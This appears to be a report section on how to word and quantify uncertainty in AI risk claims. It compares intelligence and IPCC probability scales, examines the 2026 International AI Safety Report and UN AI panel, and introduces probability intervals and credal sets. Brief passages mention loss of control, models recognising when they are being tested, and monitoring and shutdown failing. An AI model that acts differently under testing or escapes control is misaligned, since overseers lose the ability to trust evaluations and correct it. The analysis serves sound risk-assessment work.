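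The US bands meet at their edges without overlapping, so each term sets both a minimum and a maximum probability. "Very unlikely" excludes one in a million as well as one in two. But an analyst whose range is 2–25% has no term to use, because that range spans three bands. Two analysts at 19% and 21% also have to use different words for nearly the same opinion. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, has sat through debates over "likely" versus "very likely" and calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome. The contributor thinks it would have been enough to tell the customer that the event was "likely, and more than probable". But ICD 203 treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, and this disagreement over what the words mean is quite a good reason to define them.

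The British yardstick leaves gaps between its bands. Neighbouring terms always describe estimates at least five points apart, which makes them harder to confuse and prevents some arguments over borderline estimates. However, the gaps add up to 30 points out of 100, and an analyst whose estimate is 7% must either round it or give the number. There is also no term for an even chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" begins at 55%, so the analyst has to choose a term for a lower or higher probability.

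### How the IPCC arrives at a confidence level

The IPCC's other scale rates the basis for a finding. Authors first write a finding general enough to fit the evidence but still substantive. They then judge the type of evidence (such as theory, data, models or expert opinion), its amount, its quality and its consistency, and summarize it as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work give consistent results. Separately, they rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". This gives nine combinations, which authors condense into five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high and very high.

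There is no formula for turning the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Confidence rises with both, but two teams may assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report the two ratings without a confidence level. When only one rating is at the top of its scale, they assign a level if they can and otherwise report the pair. They must also include a "traceable account" in the chapter explaining how they reached their judgment.

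The 200 failed attempts are one type of evidence for the claim that real attackers would hardly ever succeed, and they come from one series of tests. The testers may not be representative of real attackers, and there are no other studies to compare the results with. The two analysts also disagree widely. A team following the IPCC's guidance would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" without adding a confidence level. For the narrower claim that another volunteer like these would fail, the same tests might count as medium evidence with high agreement, and the team could reasonably have high confidence.

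Mastrandrea and colleagues base the choice of language on how much authors can establish about a quantity. The cyberattack examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What authors can establish | Example | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or nobody understands or can measure what drives it | How a model changes "attacker culture" | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction | The model helps attackers, by an unknown amount | Confidence if possible |
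| Its order of magnitude | The model makes success about ten times as likely | Confidence if possible, and confidence in key assumptions |
| A range | The success rate is between 0.1% and 5% | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | The next attempt has a 0.5% chance of success | A likelihood term |
| A full distribution | Beta(1,201) for the success rate | The distribution, with its tails |

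In the last two cases, confidence should be "high" or "very high", and authors may then leave it unstated. A likelihood term on its own is therefore supposed to mean that the claim has a good basis.

This rule keeps teams from publishing probabilities that rest on weak evidence. The team in the running example could not call attacks by real criminals "exceptionally unlikely" merely because volunteers had failed 200 times. But a decision-maker who has to act anyway gets an honest description of the evidence with no probability, and must then estimate one while probably knowing less about the tests than the team does.

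Findings with little evidence behind them also tend not to reach the people who need them. In the IPCC's special reports of 2018 and 2019, ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up at most 1.5% of the uncertainty terms in the summaries for policymakers, which also contained almost no low-certainty statements. One author imagined governments asking why they should hear about things in which scientists had low confidence. As O'Reilly recounts, IPCC scientists noted that their fourth assessment had left out the rapid flow of polar ice sheets, a low-probability danger that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how high to build a levee. AI developers have the same problem, since the harms with the least evidence may also be the worst.

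In their 2010 note, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on unlikely outcomes with grave consequences, in numbers if possible and in words if not. They also warn that experts underestimate the chance that their whole picture of a system is wrong, and that groups converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that each group member write down an estimate before the discussion starts. A safety team could do this for the probability that its volunteers resemble real attackers, and the spread of estimates would itself be informative.

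### Confidence in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies also rate confidence separately from likelihood, usually as low, moderate or high. The National Intelligence University describes how this became compulsory. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence levels without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring reviewers to check whether reports express uncertainty properly. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence and explain its basis.

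An analyst's confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the subject. The IPCC's idea of confidence is similar, but it rates agreement among experts separately. ODNI also requires analysts to name the causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and to explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should list indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. A safety case can similarly state what evidence would settle each of its open defeaters.

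The two systems differ when the basis for a judgment is poor. Intelligence analysts can still give a likelihood and say they have low confidence in it, whereas under the IPCC's guidance the likelihood would normally be left out. On the 200 attempts, an analyst could write that an attack of this kind by an unskilled person is very unlikely to succeed. The next sentence would report low confidence, because the judgment rests on volunteers who may have given up too soon. ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers might confuse them. A decision-maker with a deadline will usually find the intelligence version more useful, provided that nobody later copies the likelihood without the confidence level.

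### What "likely" means in an IPCC report

IPCC authors often combine likelihood and confidence terms, but they disagree about what the combination means. In interviews about two of the 2019 special reports, one author said that "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust in a finding and differ only in whether the assessment is quantitative. On this view, authors can use whichever scale suits their data. Most of the other interviewees thought that a likelihood is the result of a model or statistical analysis, while confidence is the authors' opinion of whether to believe that result. A team working on glaciers had probabilities from its models but considered the models too simple, so it reported "medium confidence" and left out the likelihood. The team admitted it had not done this consistently.

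If the likelihood and confidence scales are substitutes, "very likely" means that the authors are at least 90% sure. If they are not, it may mean only that at least 90% of a model's runs gave that result, so the reader also needs to know how much the authors trust the model.

Dethier looked at where the IPCC's probabilities came from. In 2013 the IPCC wrote that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming since 1951. The range came from the 90% confidence intervals of two studies that used classical statistics. For climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, the probabilities came from Bayesian studies, which start from a prior distribution. The sixth report combined both kinds of study. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17°C, a classical one 0.92–1.30°C and another 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the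 smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely".

No standard interpretation of probability fits a range built in this way. Dethier concludes that a likelihood term stands for a score from 0 to 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method available. This reading describes the IPCC's practice well and lets authors summarise a field whose members use many methods. But it makes the terms much less useful to decision-makers, who can put a 90% degree of belief straight into a calculation of expected damage but can't do the same with a 90% compatibility score. Dethier recognises that this is a problem for officials who use the terms in such calculations.

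Even in a simple case, two analysts can apply the IPCC scale correctly to the same results and choose different terms because they used different statistical methods. The 95% confidence interval for the 200 failed attempts runs up to 1.5%, so the lowest IPCC term that covers all of it is "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). An analyst who started from the Beta(1,99) distribution would be 95% sure, after the same 200 failures, that the success rate is below 1%, which fits "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%).

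Authors also use their judgment to adjust terms. The two studies behind the 2013 finding would have justified "very likely", but the authors lowered it to "likely" to allow for errors that the statistics did not cover. In other places they kept the likelihood and added a confidence level. Dethier suggests that authors change the likelihood if they know that the missing uncertainty would weaken the finding, and use the confidence level if they don't know whether it would weaken or strengthen it. The direction of the doubt about the volunteers is mostly known, because real attackers would probably do better. A developer should therefore raise its estimate of the success rate, and use the confidence rating to express its uncertainty about the size of that increase.

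Combining the scales can give the same event two probability ranges with different levels of confidence. The 2013 report found, with high confidence, that climate sensitivity is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it is "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C. The first finding leaves at most a 34% chance of a value outside its range, so it also implies, apparently with high confidence, that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 34%. The second finding gives a narrower range for that chance, with medium confidence. The two are consistent if confidence applies to the range, since a wider range is easier to support. One proposal builds a formal model on this idea.

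In 2017 Katharine Mach and several colleagues, who between them had served the IPCC as authors, co-chairs and advisers, proposed a simpler system. They wanted to drop the confidence scale, merge evidence and agreement into five levels of "scientific understanding", and prefer a likelihood alone wherever authors could give one. This would spare readers much confusion, but it would also hide changes in the weight of evidence. The IPCC gave the same "likely" range for climate sensitivity in 1990 and in 2013, although the second drew on 23 more years of research. A likelihood alone would have made the two findings look identical. The IPCC kept both the confidence and likelihood scales in its sixth report.

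### Arguing over the words

Defining terms does not stop governments from contesting the wording. Governments approve each IPCC summary line by line, and O'Reilly describes the session that approved the physical-science summary in the summer of 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. A co-chair replied that this was a fact, and the meeting settled on a reference to warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land". In another passage, the Saudi delegates preferred "main" to "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not a calibrated term. Germany wanted stronger wording and asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would go on warming faster than the ocean. IPCC authors answered that natural variation could mask the difference in the near term.

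O'Reilly regards some of these interventions as a cynical use of the rules to slow the meeting down. The German delegate's question, however, shows the rules working, because the definition gave the delegate and the authors a precise claim to debate. More may be lost before the meeting, when authors drop statements they expect to be too contentious. A developer's safety, legal and commercial staff could have similar arguments over "very unlikely" in private, and outsiders would have no record of who asked for which word.

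Once a report defines "likely" as 66–100%, its authors can no longer use the word casually. IPCC authors found this restriction surprisingly hard to follow. One of the 2019 reports states that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently without a probability in mind. One author described having to write "it is expected that" instead of "likely". Several blamed such lapses on a lack of time and training, and some chapter teams added the uncertainty terms only after they had written the text. The number of terms makes the problem worse. The summaries for policymakers averaged about four per page in the fourth assessment and eleven in the 2019 reports.

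### The words applied to AI risk

The IPCC's scale lacks detail at very low probabilities, where AI safety needs it most, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1%. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts a year and $2 million of damage from each success, a 1% chance per attempt means $20 million of expected damage a year, while a one-in-a-million chance means $2,000. The scale describes both chances as "exceptionally unlikely". The term is even less useful for catastrophic risks. RobotCorp, the hypothetical firm with a coding agent, set itself a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the risk of unacceptable harm over three months. A risk of 1 in 100 would be 100 times that limit and still fall in the IPCC's lowest category.

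The intelligence scales do no better with rare events. The lowest British term covers everything up to 5%, and the US scale starts at 1%, so a US analyst has no defined term for anything rarer. A scale could add terms for 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but assessors would seldom have the evidence to use them. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 failed attacks in a row to bring the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval down to 1%, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Both figures assume that the testers resemble real attackers.

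Likelihood terms also change as claims combine. Suppose a safety case needs three independent claims to be true, and each is 90% probable, which is just enough for "very likely". The probability that all three are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

so the conclusion is only "likely". With a fourth such claim the figure falls to 65.6%, on the very edge of that term, and with seven it is 48%, or "about as likely as not". A safety case in which every line reads "very likely" can therefore support a top claim that is no better than a coin toss. The reader can't do the sum from the words either, because "very likely" might mean 90% or 99.9%, and seven claims at 99.9% give 99.3%. Confidence levels have no arithmetic at all. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to assess a conditional finding separately from the finding on which it depends, but they provide no rule for combining the levels.

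A small chance of harm per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If each attempt at a cyberattack has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, any one attempt is "exceptionally unlikely" to succeed. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, which is "virtually certain". A developer could correctly use either phrase in a safety case, so the developer has to specify whether the probability is per attempt, per user or per year.

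A 2024 proposal recommended that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public statements about risk. Climate scientists had used the terms for decades in an equally heated debate, and borrowing them would save AI safety researchers from having to negotiate their own scale. Because AI researchers sometimes need to discuss much more extreme probabilities, the proposal also suggested numbers for those cases. One reader of the proposal suggested printing the range or estimate in brackets straight after the word, as in "extremely unlikely (0–5%)". This is better than the scale itself, because nobody has to look up a table and writers can use whatever phrase suits the sentence. There has been little visible uptake in developers' safety cases.

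The number in brackets has to be the assessor's own. "Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" only repeats the definition, which covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, whereas "exceptionally unlikely (about 1 in 5,000)" gives a specific probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that readers may adjust the meaning of a likelihood term to the severity of the outcome. A printed figure is harder to reinterpret, which matters for grave harms. For the 200 attempts, a developer could write that another attempt by a similar volunteer is extremely unlikely to succeed (95% confidence interval 0–1.5%), then add that evidence about real attackers is limited and that its analysts' estimates for them range from 0.55% to 12.2%.

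## How international AI assessments express uncertainty

Governments have asked international panels of scientists to assess AI, as they asked the IPCC to assess the climate. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the most capable general-purpose systems. Its advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UN General Assembly created a separate panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025, which published its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

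These assessments resemble the IPCC's but do not share its vocabulary for uncertainty. The United Nations panel defines no scale for likelihood or confidence in the body of its report. Bengio and colleagues define none in their introduction, glossary, or sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In the glossary, they define risk as the combined probability and severity of a harm, but they include no entry for "likely", "plausible" or "confidence". They caution at the start of the chapter on risks that including a risk there does not mean it is likely.

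The report labels its evidence in other ways. Each section on a risk lists gaps in the evidence and what has changed since the previous edition. An asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. These labels help readers judge the sources, but readers have to infer the authors' confidence from ordinary prose. The table sorts that prose by how much information it gives about probability.

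| Kind of statement | Example | Probability a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Description of evidence | There is "strong evidence" that criminals use AI in cyberattacks | Close to 100% for the use, none for the extra damage |
| Report of disagreement | Some experts find loss of control "implausible" and others do not | A very wide range, with no indication of how many experts hold each view |
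| "Plausible" | AI progress could plateau by 2030, or speed up dramatically | More than zero |
| "Cannot rule out" | A model might help a novice make a biological weapon | More than some level that nobody has stated |
| Projection of a trend | AI will handle days-long tasks by 2030 if the trend continues | None, unless the reader knows how probable it is that the trend continues |
| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 work like human remote workers | None |
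| Forecast | A 20% chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress | 20%, according to the people asked |

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues are sure that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in them, but leave open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe, because better detection could also explain the recorded increase.

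Some percentages in this section could be mistaken for probabilities of harm. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Neither figure is the chance that an attack succeeds. In the running example, the volunteers could have completed 80% of the steps on every attempt and still failed all 200 attempts.

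The section's summary also states without qualification that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The evidence was that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and that in research settings AI systems lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. This evidence supports "rarely succeed" better than "cannot". A confidence level would have shown how certain the stronger claim was meant to be.

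Evidence on biological weapons has much the same problem as the 200 attempts. "Uplift studies" compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Laws and treaties restrict realistic tests, so participants usually work on harmless substitute tasks. Earlier studies mostly found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and the models they tested are now out of date. A newer study, marked with the asterisk for industry, found that AI helped substantially. Bengio and colleagues call this evidence "mixed". An IPCC team would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood.

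Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make such weapons. That wording means only that testing did not settle the matter, and it would fit a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. It is more informative with numbers, as elsewhere in the report, where studies suggest that AI training methods become about three times as efficient each year but cannot rule out anything from two to six times.

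The United Nations panel lists the malicious use of biology among the areas where it cannot yet draw "confident scientific conclusions". The panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The list, which also covers productivity, jobs and the effectiveness of AI regulation, is the closest either report comes to a confidence rating. It omits cyberattacks and loss of control, but the panel offers it only as a set of examples, so a topic's absence does not imply that the panel is confident about it.

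Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes three expert opinions about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The 2026 edition gives no time frame and describes only two groups, one that finds such scenarios implausible and one that finds them likely enough to deserve attention given their severity. It no longer lists a group that simply thinks loss of control is likely. Those experts may have changed their minds, or the new edition may combine two groups to save space, so readers cannot tell whether expert concern rose or fell during 2025.

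The 2026 edition explains why the experts disagree. They differ over what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. A regulator can look for evidence on each of these points, which a single averaged probability would have hidden. The United Nations panel says only that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. It gives no starting level, so the phrase could describe a risk that doubles from one in a million or from one in ten.

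Both editions are much firmer about the present, stating that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues base this claim partly on tests, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The IPCC's guidance would have required the authors to weigh that problem before assigning the claim a confidence level.

### Scenarios for 2030

Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to show how far AI might progress by 2030. Each scenario includes a path that could lead to it and a historical parallel.

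| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and dependent on human support | Airliner speeds, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that work on a computer but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can complete many professional tasks lasting a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
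| Progress accelerates | As good as people, or better, at cognitive work | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Planners can use such scenarios to check a decision against several futures without first agreeing on which will happen. The 200 failed attempts might remain a fair guide to the next few models if progress stalls. If progress accelerates, the tested model will soon be obsolete, and the developer needs a plan for repeating the tests.

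Nothing in the OECD's analysis supports giving each of its four scenarios a 25% probability, although readers can easily assume they are equally likely when they are listed together. If the OECD had split "progress stalls" into two scenarios, one caused by falling investment and the other by technical limits, a reader who spread probability evenly would give a stall 40% instead of 25%, without any new evidence about AI.

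Projections that assume a trend will continue have a similar weakness, because that condition doesn't account for uncertainty about the trend's rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, and they project future lengths on the condition that this continues. Five months later, the United Nations panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. Over three years, task length would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and 512-fold if it doubled every four.

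### Forecasts with numbers

Bengio and colleagues give probabilities for some questions, and many of these probabilities come from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

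Readers can check these forecasts against events, and the event in the second has already happened, earlier than the median forecast. By July 2026 the United Nations panel had reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, which go up to research-level problems. An early result doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, because the forecast gave a 50% chance of one. To judge the forecasters, readers would need to know the probability they gave to such a score by mid-2026, which the median alone doesn't reveal. The median is more useful than the word "plausible", but a published range would have been more useful still.

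A pilot study in the same report covered a topic closer to a safety risk. Participants estimated the chance that AI research would speed up enough to make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

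If the 18% belongs with the superforecasters' 8%, a reader can recover something the authors do not state. Let q be the probability that AI reaches the month-long milestone. The overall chance of the speed-up has to be at least 0.18q, because the speed-up might also happen without the milestone. So

0.18q ≤ 0.08,

and q is at most about 44%. Group medians do not have to fit together exactly, so this is only a rough limit. Even so, it says more about the superforecasters' expectations than any of the four scenarios does. The milestone also resembles the OECD's third scenario, in which AI completes month-long professional tasks. The report sets out the scenarios and the forecasts separately, and it would be more useful if somebody asked forecasters how probable each scenario is and how probable each serious harm would be within it.

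The United Nations panel cites a large survey that asked economists, AI researchers and others to forecast US productivity growth. The median forecast was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI progress was rapid. Most of the disagreement was between people who assumed the same AI progress but expected different effects on the economy. Agreeing on a scenario for AI's abilities may therefore leave much of the disagreement about its economic effects unresolved.

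The survey also shows that a number can be as unclear as a word. The panel's main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, but its footnote calls it productivity growth. These are very different claims, since productivity would grow somewhat without AI. A probability scale would not fix this, because the doubt is about what the 1.2% measures.

Most numerical forecasts in the two reports are about test scores, electricity and the economy. Neither report gives a probability for a major AI-enabled cyberattack, a biological attack or loss of control, although governments asked for them largely because of such dangers.

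### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its harms arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The United Nations panel describes the same problem and adds that the evidence may arrive too late to use.

A regulator who reviewed the 200 failed attempts would face this choice. The best evidence about determined criminals is what they do once they have the model, and some of the harm may have happened by then.

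Bengio mentions two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. Under one, new evidence of a risk triggers safeguards that the developer has prepared in advance. Under the other, a developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. They differ in who bears the consequences of uncertainty. The doubt about the volunteers would probably not delay release under the first arrangement, because nobody has yet shown that real attackers do better, but it might well delay release under the second.

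Whether the two mistakes are about equally bad, as the word "dilemma" suggests, depends on how probable the harm is, how severe it would be, and how soon better evidence would arrive. A government can reasonably wait for a good study if the risk is one in a million, but waiting is much harder to defend if the risk is one in ten and the harm is irreversible. The reports describe severity in some detail but mostly leave readers to estimate the probability, even though readers usually know less about AI than the people who wrote the reports.

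### The same judgements on an intelligence scale

US and British intelligence analysts choose their probability words from published scales. Bengio and colleagues quote a threat assessment's judgment that influence operations "will almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume". If the assessment used either scale, "almost certainly" meant a probability of at least 95%. Without a scale, the analysts might have written that influence operations are "expected" to become more sophisticated and more numerous. That sounds similar, but an analyst who was only 60% sure could also have written it. A reviewer could not score the forecast, because "expected" does not specify how often such forecasts should come true.

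Undefined probability words also appear in the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They base both judgements on several sources reporting that attackers use AI for these purposes, and the first also on the work being clearly within AI's abilities. Readers can tell which judgement is stronger and why, but not how much stronger, because the meaning of "very likely" depends on the scale.

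Even with a named scale, "contributed" would be too vague. A single AI-written email contributes to phishing, so the claim could be 99% probable and a government would still learn almost nothing from it about how much AI matters. An analyst would need a claim about size, for example that AI caused at least a tenth of the increase. Given the report's account of how hard it is to establish causes, it seems that nobody could yet put a high probability on such a claim, and a likelihood scale is most useful when applying it helps authors notice this.

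### Should AI panels adopt a formal scale?

The best reason to adopt a rating for the evidence is that readers could compare editions. In early 2025 Bengio reported that a major AI company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". A year later, several companies could not rule out a risk, and in July the United Nations panel called the extent of the risk poorly understood. These statements may reflect a growing danger, growing caution among companies, or only different wordings for the same evidence. Similarly, the 2025 and 2026 editions both leave it uncertain whether cyberattackers or defenders will gain more from AI, although the evidence about AI's abilities grew considerably in between. A rating would have recorded that growth even though the conclusion stayed the same.

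A formal system would also make judgements easier to trace. IPCC authors have to explain in the chapter how they reached each rating. Both AI panels cite a large literature, but readers can't tell from a citation how the panel weighed one fact against others. An outsider can't tell why a mixture of weak older studies and one strong industry study led a panel to call the evidence "mixed" rather than, say, "limited but worrying". The United Nations panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists agree and disagree, which is one of the two purposes of the IPCC's confidence levels.

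International AI assessments could probably adopt a scale for words like "likely" with less political difficulty than the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The International AI Safety Report gives its writers full discretion over its content, and the countries' nominees provide only technical advice. The UN panel also controls its own text, although it needs broad agreement among its 40 members.

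One serious argument against using the IPCC's likelihood scale for AI is that the literature is thin. Climate scientists can often compare many models and decades of observations, but on some questions about AI there are only a handful of studies, and a developer paid for several of them. Most of the important findings about AI would not qualify for a likelihood term under the IPCC's rules, so authors would either leave the scale unused or apply it to findings that don't qualify.

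AI also changes faster than the panels can publish. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers evidence published before December 2025. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the United Nations panel reports that the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% within about a year. If the February report had called autonomous cyberattacks "very unlikely", readers might have kept quoting the phrase long after the evidence had changed. Vague wording goes out of date just as easily, but policymakers are less tempted to quote it. Panels could reduce the risk by dating each likelihood term and naming a result that would lead them to withdraw it, such as a model completing a full simulated attack without help.

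When experts disagree fundamentally, a single likelihood term may not represent their views. Some think loss of control is implausible and others think it is likely, so no narrow probability range covers both groups, and a middle term such as "about as likely as not" would describe a view that neither group holds. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would be accurate but less informative than the current text, which identifies the points in dispute.

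A common scale could also make very different kinds of ignorance look alike. Uplift studies of biological weapons are small and imperfect, but researchers can run larger ones. Researchers have never had a case of loss of control to study, and much of the argument about it is theoretical. Both risks might be rated "low confidence", and an official with a research budget could not tell from that label that funding could fill the first gap in evidence much sooner than the second.

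These objections apply mainly to likelihood terms. They are much weaker against a rating of evidence and agreement, which is designed for subjects where evidence is thin and experts disagree, and which authors can add to their existing explanations. The panels could introduce that rating now and give likelihoods only for outcomes that can be checked later, as the 2026 report already does for FrontierMath. The drawback is that the gravest risks would still have no probability, and governments making decisions about them would need another way to express the range of expert opinion.

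## Probability intervals and credal sets

Experts who cannot agree on one probability can publish the lowest and the highest that any of them would defend. The two analysts who disagreed about the volunteers put the chance that a real attacker's attempt succeeds at 0.55% and 12.2%. Together they could report the probability interval [0.55%, 12.2%], whose ends are called the lower and upper probabilities of success. If the two ends are equal, the interval is an ordinary point probability. The interval [0, 1] is called vacuous because it rules nothing out.

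The interval for an event also determines the interval for its opposite, because the upper probability that something happens is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't. The analysts' figures therefore give failure a lower probability of 87.8%. The lower probabilities of success and failure add up to only 88.35%, and the analysts leave the other 11.65% uncommitted. Point probabilities for success and failure always add up to 100%, so they can't show that evidence is lacking.

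### Betting prices and permissible probabilities

Someone who gives an event a 2% probability should regard $2 as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Walley's (1999) *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* allows the buying and selling prices to differ. The lower probability sets the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability sets the least they would sell it for. With the analysts' interval, a person would pay up to 55 cents, would sell for $12.20 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. With the vacuous interval, they would pay nothing and sell only for the full $100.

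Declining both sides of a bet seems reasonable for someone with very little evidence, but a point probability makes at least one side of every bet acceptable. Critics reply that people also turn down bets for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions two: holding out for very favourable odds and suspecting that whoever offers the bet knows more. So a gap between the prices may reflect something other than a lack of evidence.

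Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguished two reasons for using a set of probabilities. The first, imprecision, is that a person has one exact degree of belief that nobody can measure exactly, so the set lists the values it might have. The second, indeterminacy, is that the person has no single exact degree of belief, and every probability in the set is permissible for deciding what to do. Declining to choose one "may derive from a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence would make any choice arbitrary.

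A regulator who receives the interval [0.55%, 12.2%] needs to know whether the developer means it as imprecise or indeterminate in Levi's sense. If it is imprecise, the developer has a more exact estimate, and the regulator can press for it. If it is indeterminate, the developer has no such estimate, so pressing will only produce an invented figure, and the range will narrow only with better evidence about attackers.

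### Why a set holds more than intervals

Levi illustrates indeterminacy with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The permissible probabilities of drawing black run from 0 to 2/3, and so do those of drawing yellow. But the two probabilities sum to 2/3 in every permissible distribution, so a higher probability for black means a lower one for yellow. A credal set preserves this constraint, unlike two separate intervals, because each of its members is a probability distribution over all three colours.

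Walley uses a football match to show how reducing a credal set to intervals can lose information. Suppose someone judges only that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The distributions that fit these judgements give a win a probability of 1/3 to 1/2, a draw 1/4 to 1/2 and a loss 0 to 1/3. A reader who sees only these intervals cannot rule out a win at 1/3 and a draw at 1/2, although the person judged a win at least as likely as a draw. If the team is then known not to have lost, the lower bound on the probability of a win is 1/2 under the full credal set but only 2/5 under the intervals.

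A safety case can lose information in the same way. Suppose a developer gives a volunteer's next attempt a 0–1% chance of success and a real attacker's attempt a 0–6% chance. These intervals are consistent with a 1% chance for the volunteer and a 0% chance for the attacker. A developer who believes that real attackers are at least as capable as volunteers can rule out every distribution that gives the attacker a lower chance than the volunteer, but both intervals stay the same.

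Most definitions require a credal set to be closed, meaning it includes its limits, and convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Levi wanted convexity because an average of two conflicting views is a possible compromise between them. But a compromise can contradict something both sides agree on. Suppose two analysts agree that monitoring and shutdown fail independently, but one gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The equally weighted average of their distributions gives each failure a probability of 1/2 and gives both failing a probability of 5/18, or about 28%. Independence would require 25%, so the convex set contains a distribution that both analysts reject.

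### Other ranges that look similar

A probability interval is easy to confuse with two other ranges that a developer might report from the same 200 attempts.

| Kind of range | What it bounds | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The unknown success rate, by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of studies | 0–1.5% |
| Interval around a forecast | A future outcome, under one probability distribution | At most 16 successes in the next 1,000 volunteer attempts, with 95% probability |
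| Probability interval | The probability of an event | 0.55–12.2% for a real attacker's attempt |

The forecast in the table comes from someone who first treated all success rates as equally plausible. They are unsure how many attempts will succeed but still give the next attempt one exact probability, 1 in 202. Only the probability interval expresses doubt about which probability to use.

### Claims with unknown connections

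Some ranges follow from point probabilities by arithmetic. A safety case may give a probability for each of two claims, A and B, without establishing how they are connected. The Fréchet bounds then give the possible probabilities that both are true:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because two claims cannot both be true more often than the less probable one is true. The lower bound is reached when the claims are never both false, so their probabilities of being false add up. Walley gives the example of two tosses of a fair coin in which someone may secretly set the second to match or reverse the first. Each toss has a 50% chance of heads, but the chance of two heads can be anything from 0% to 50%.

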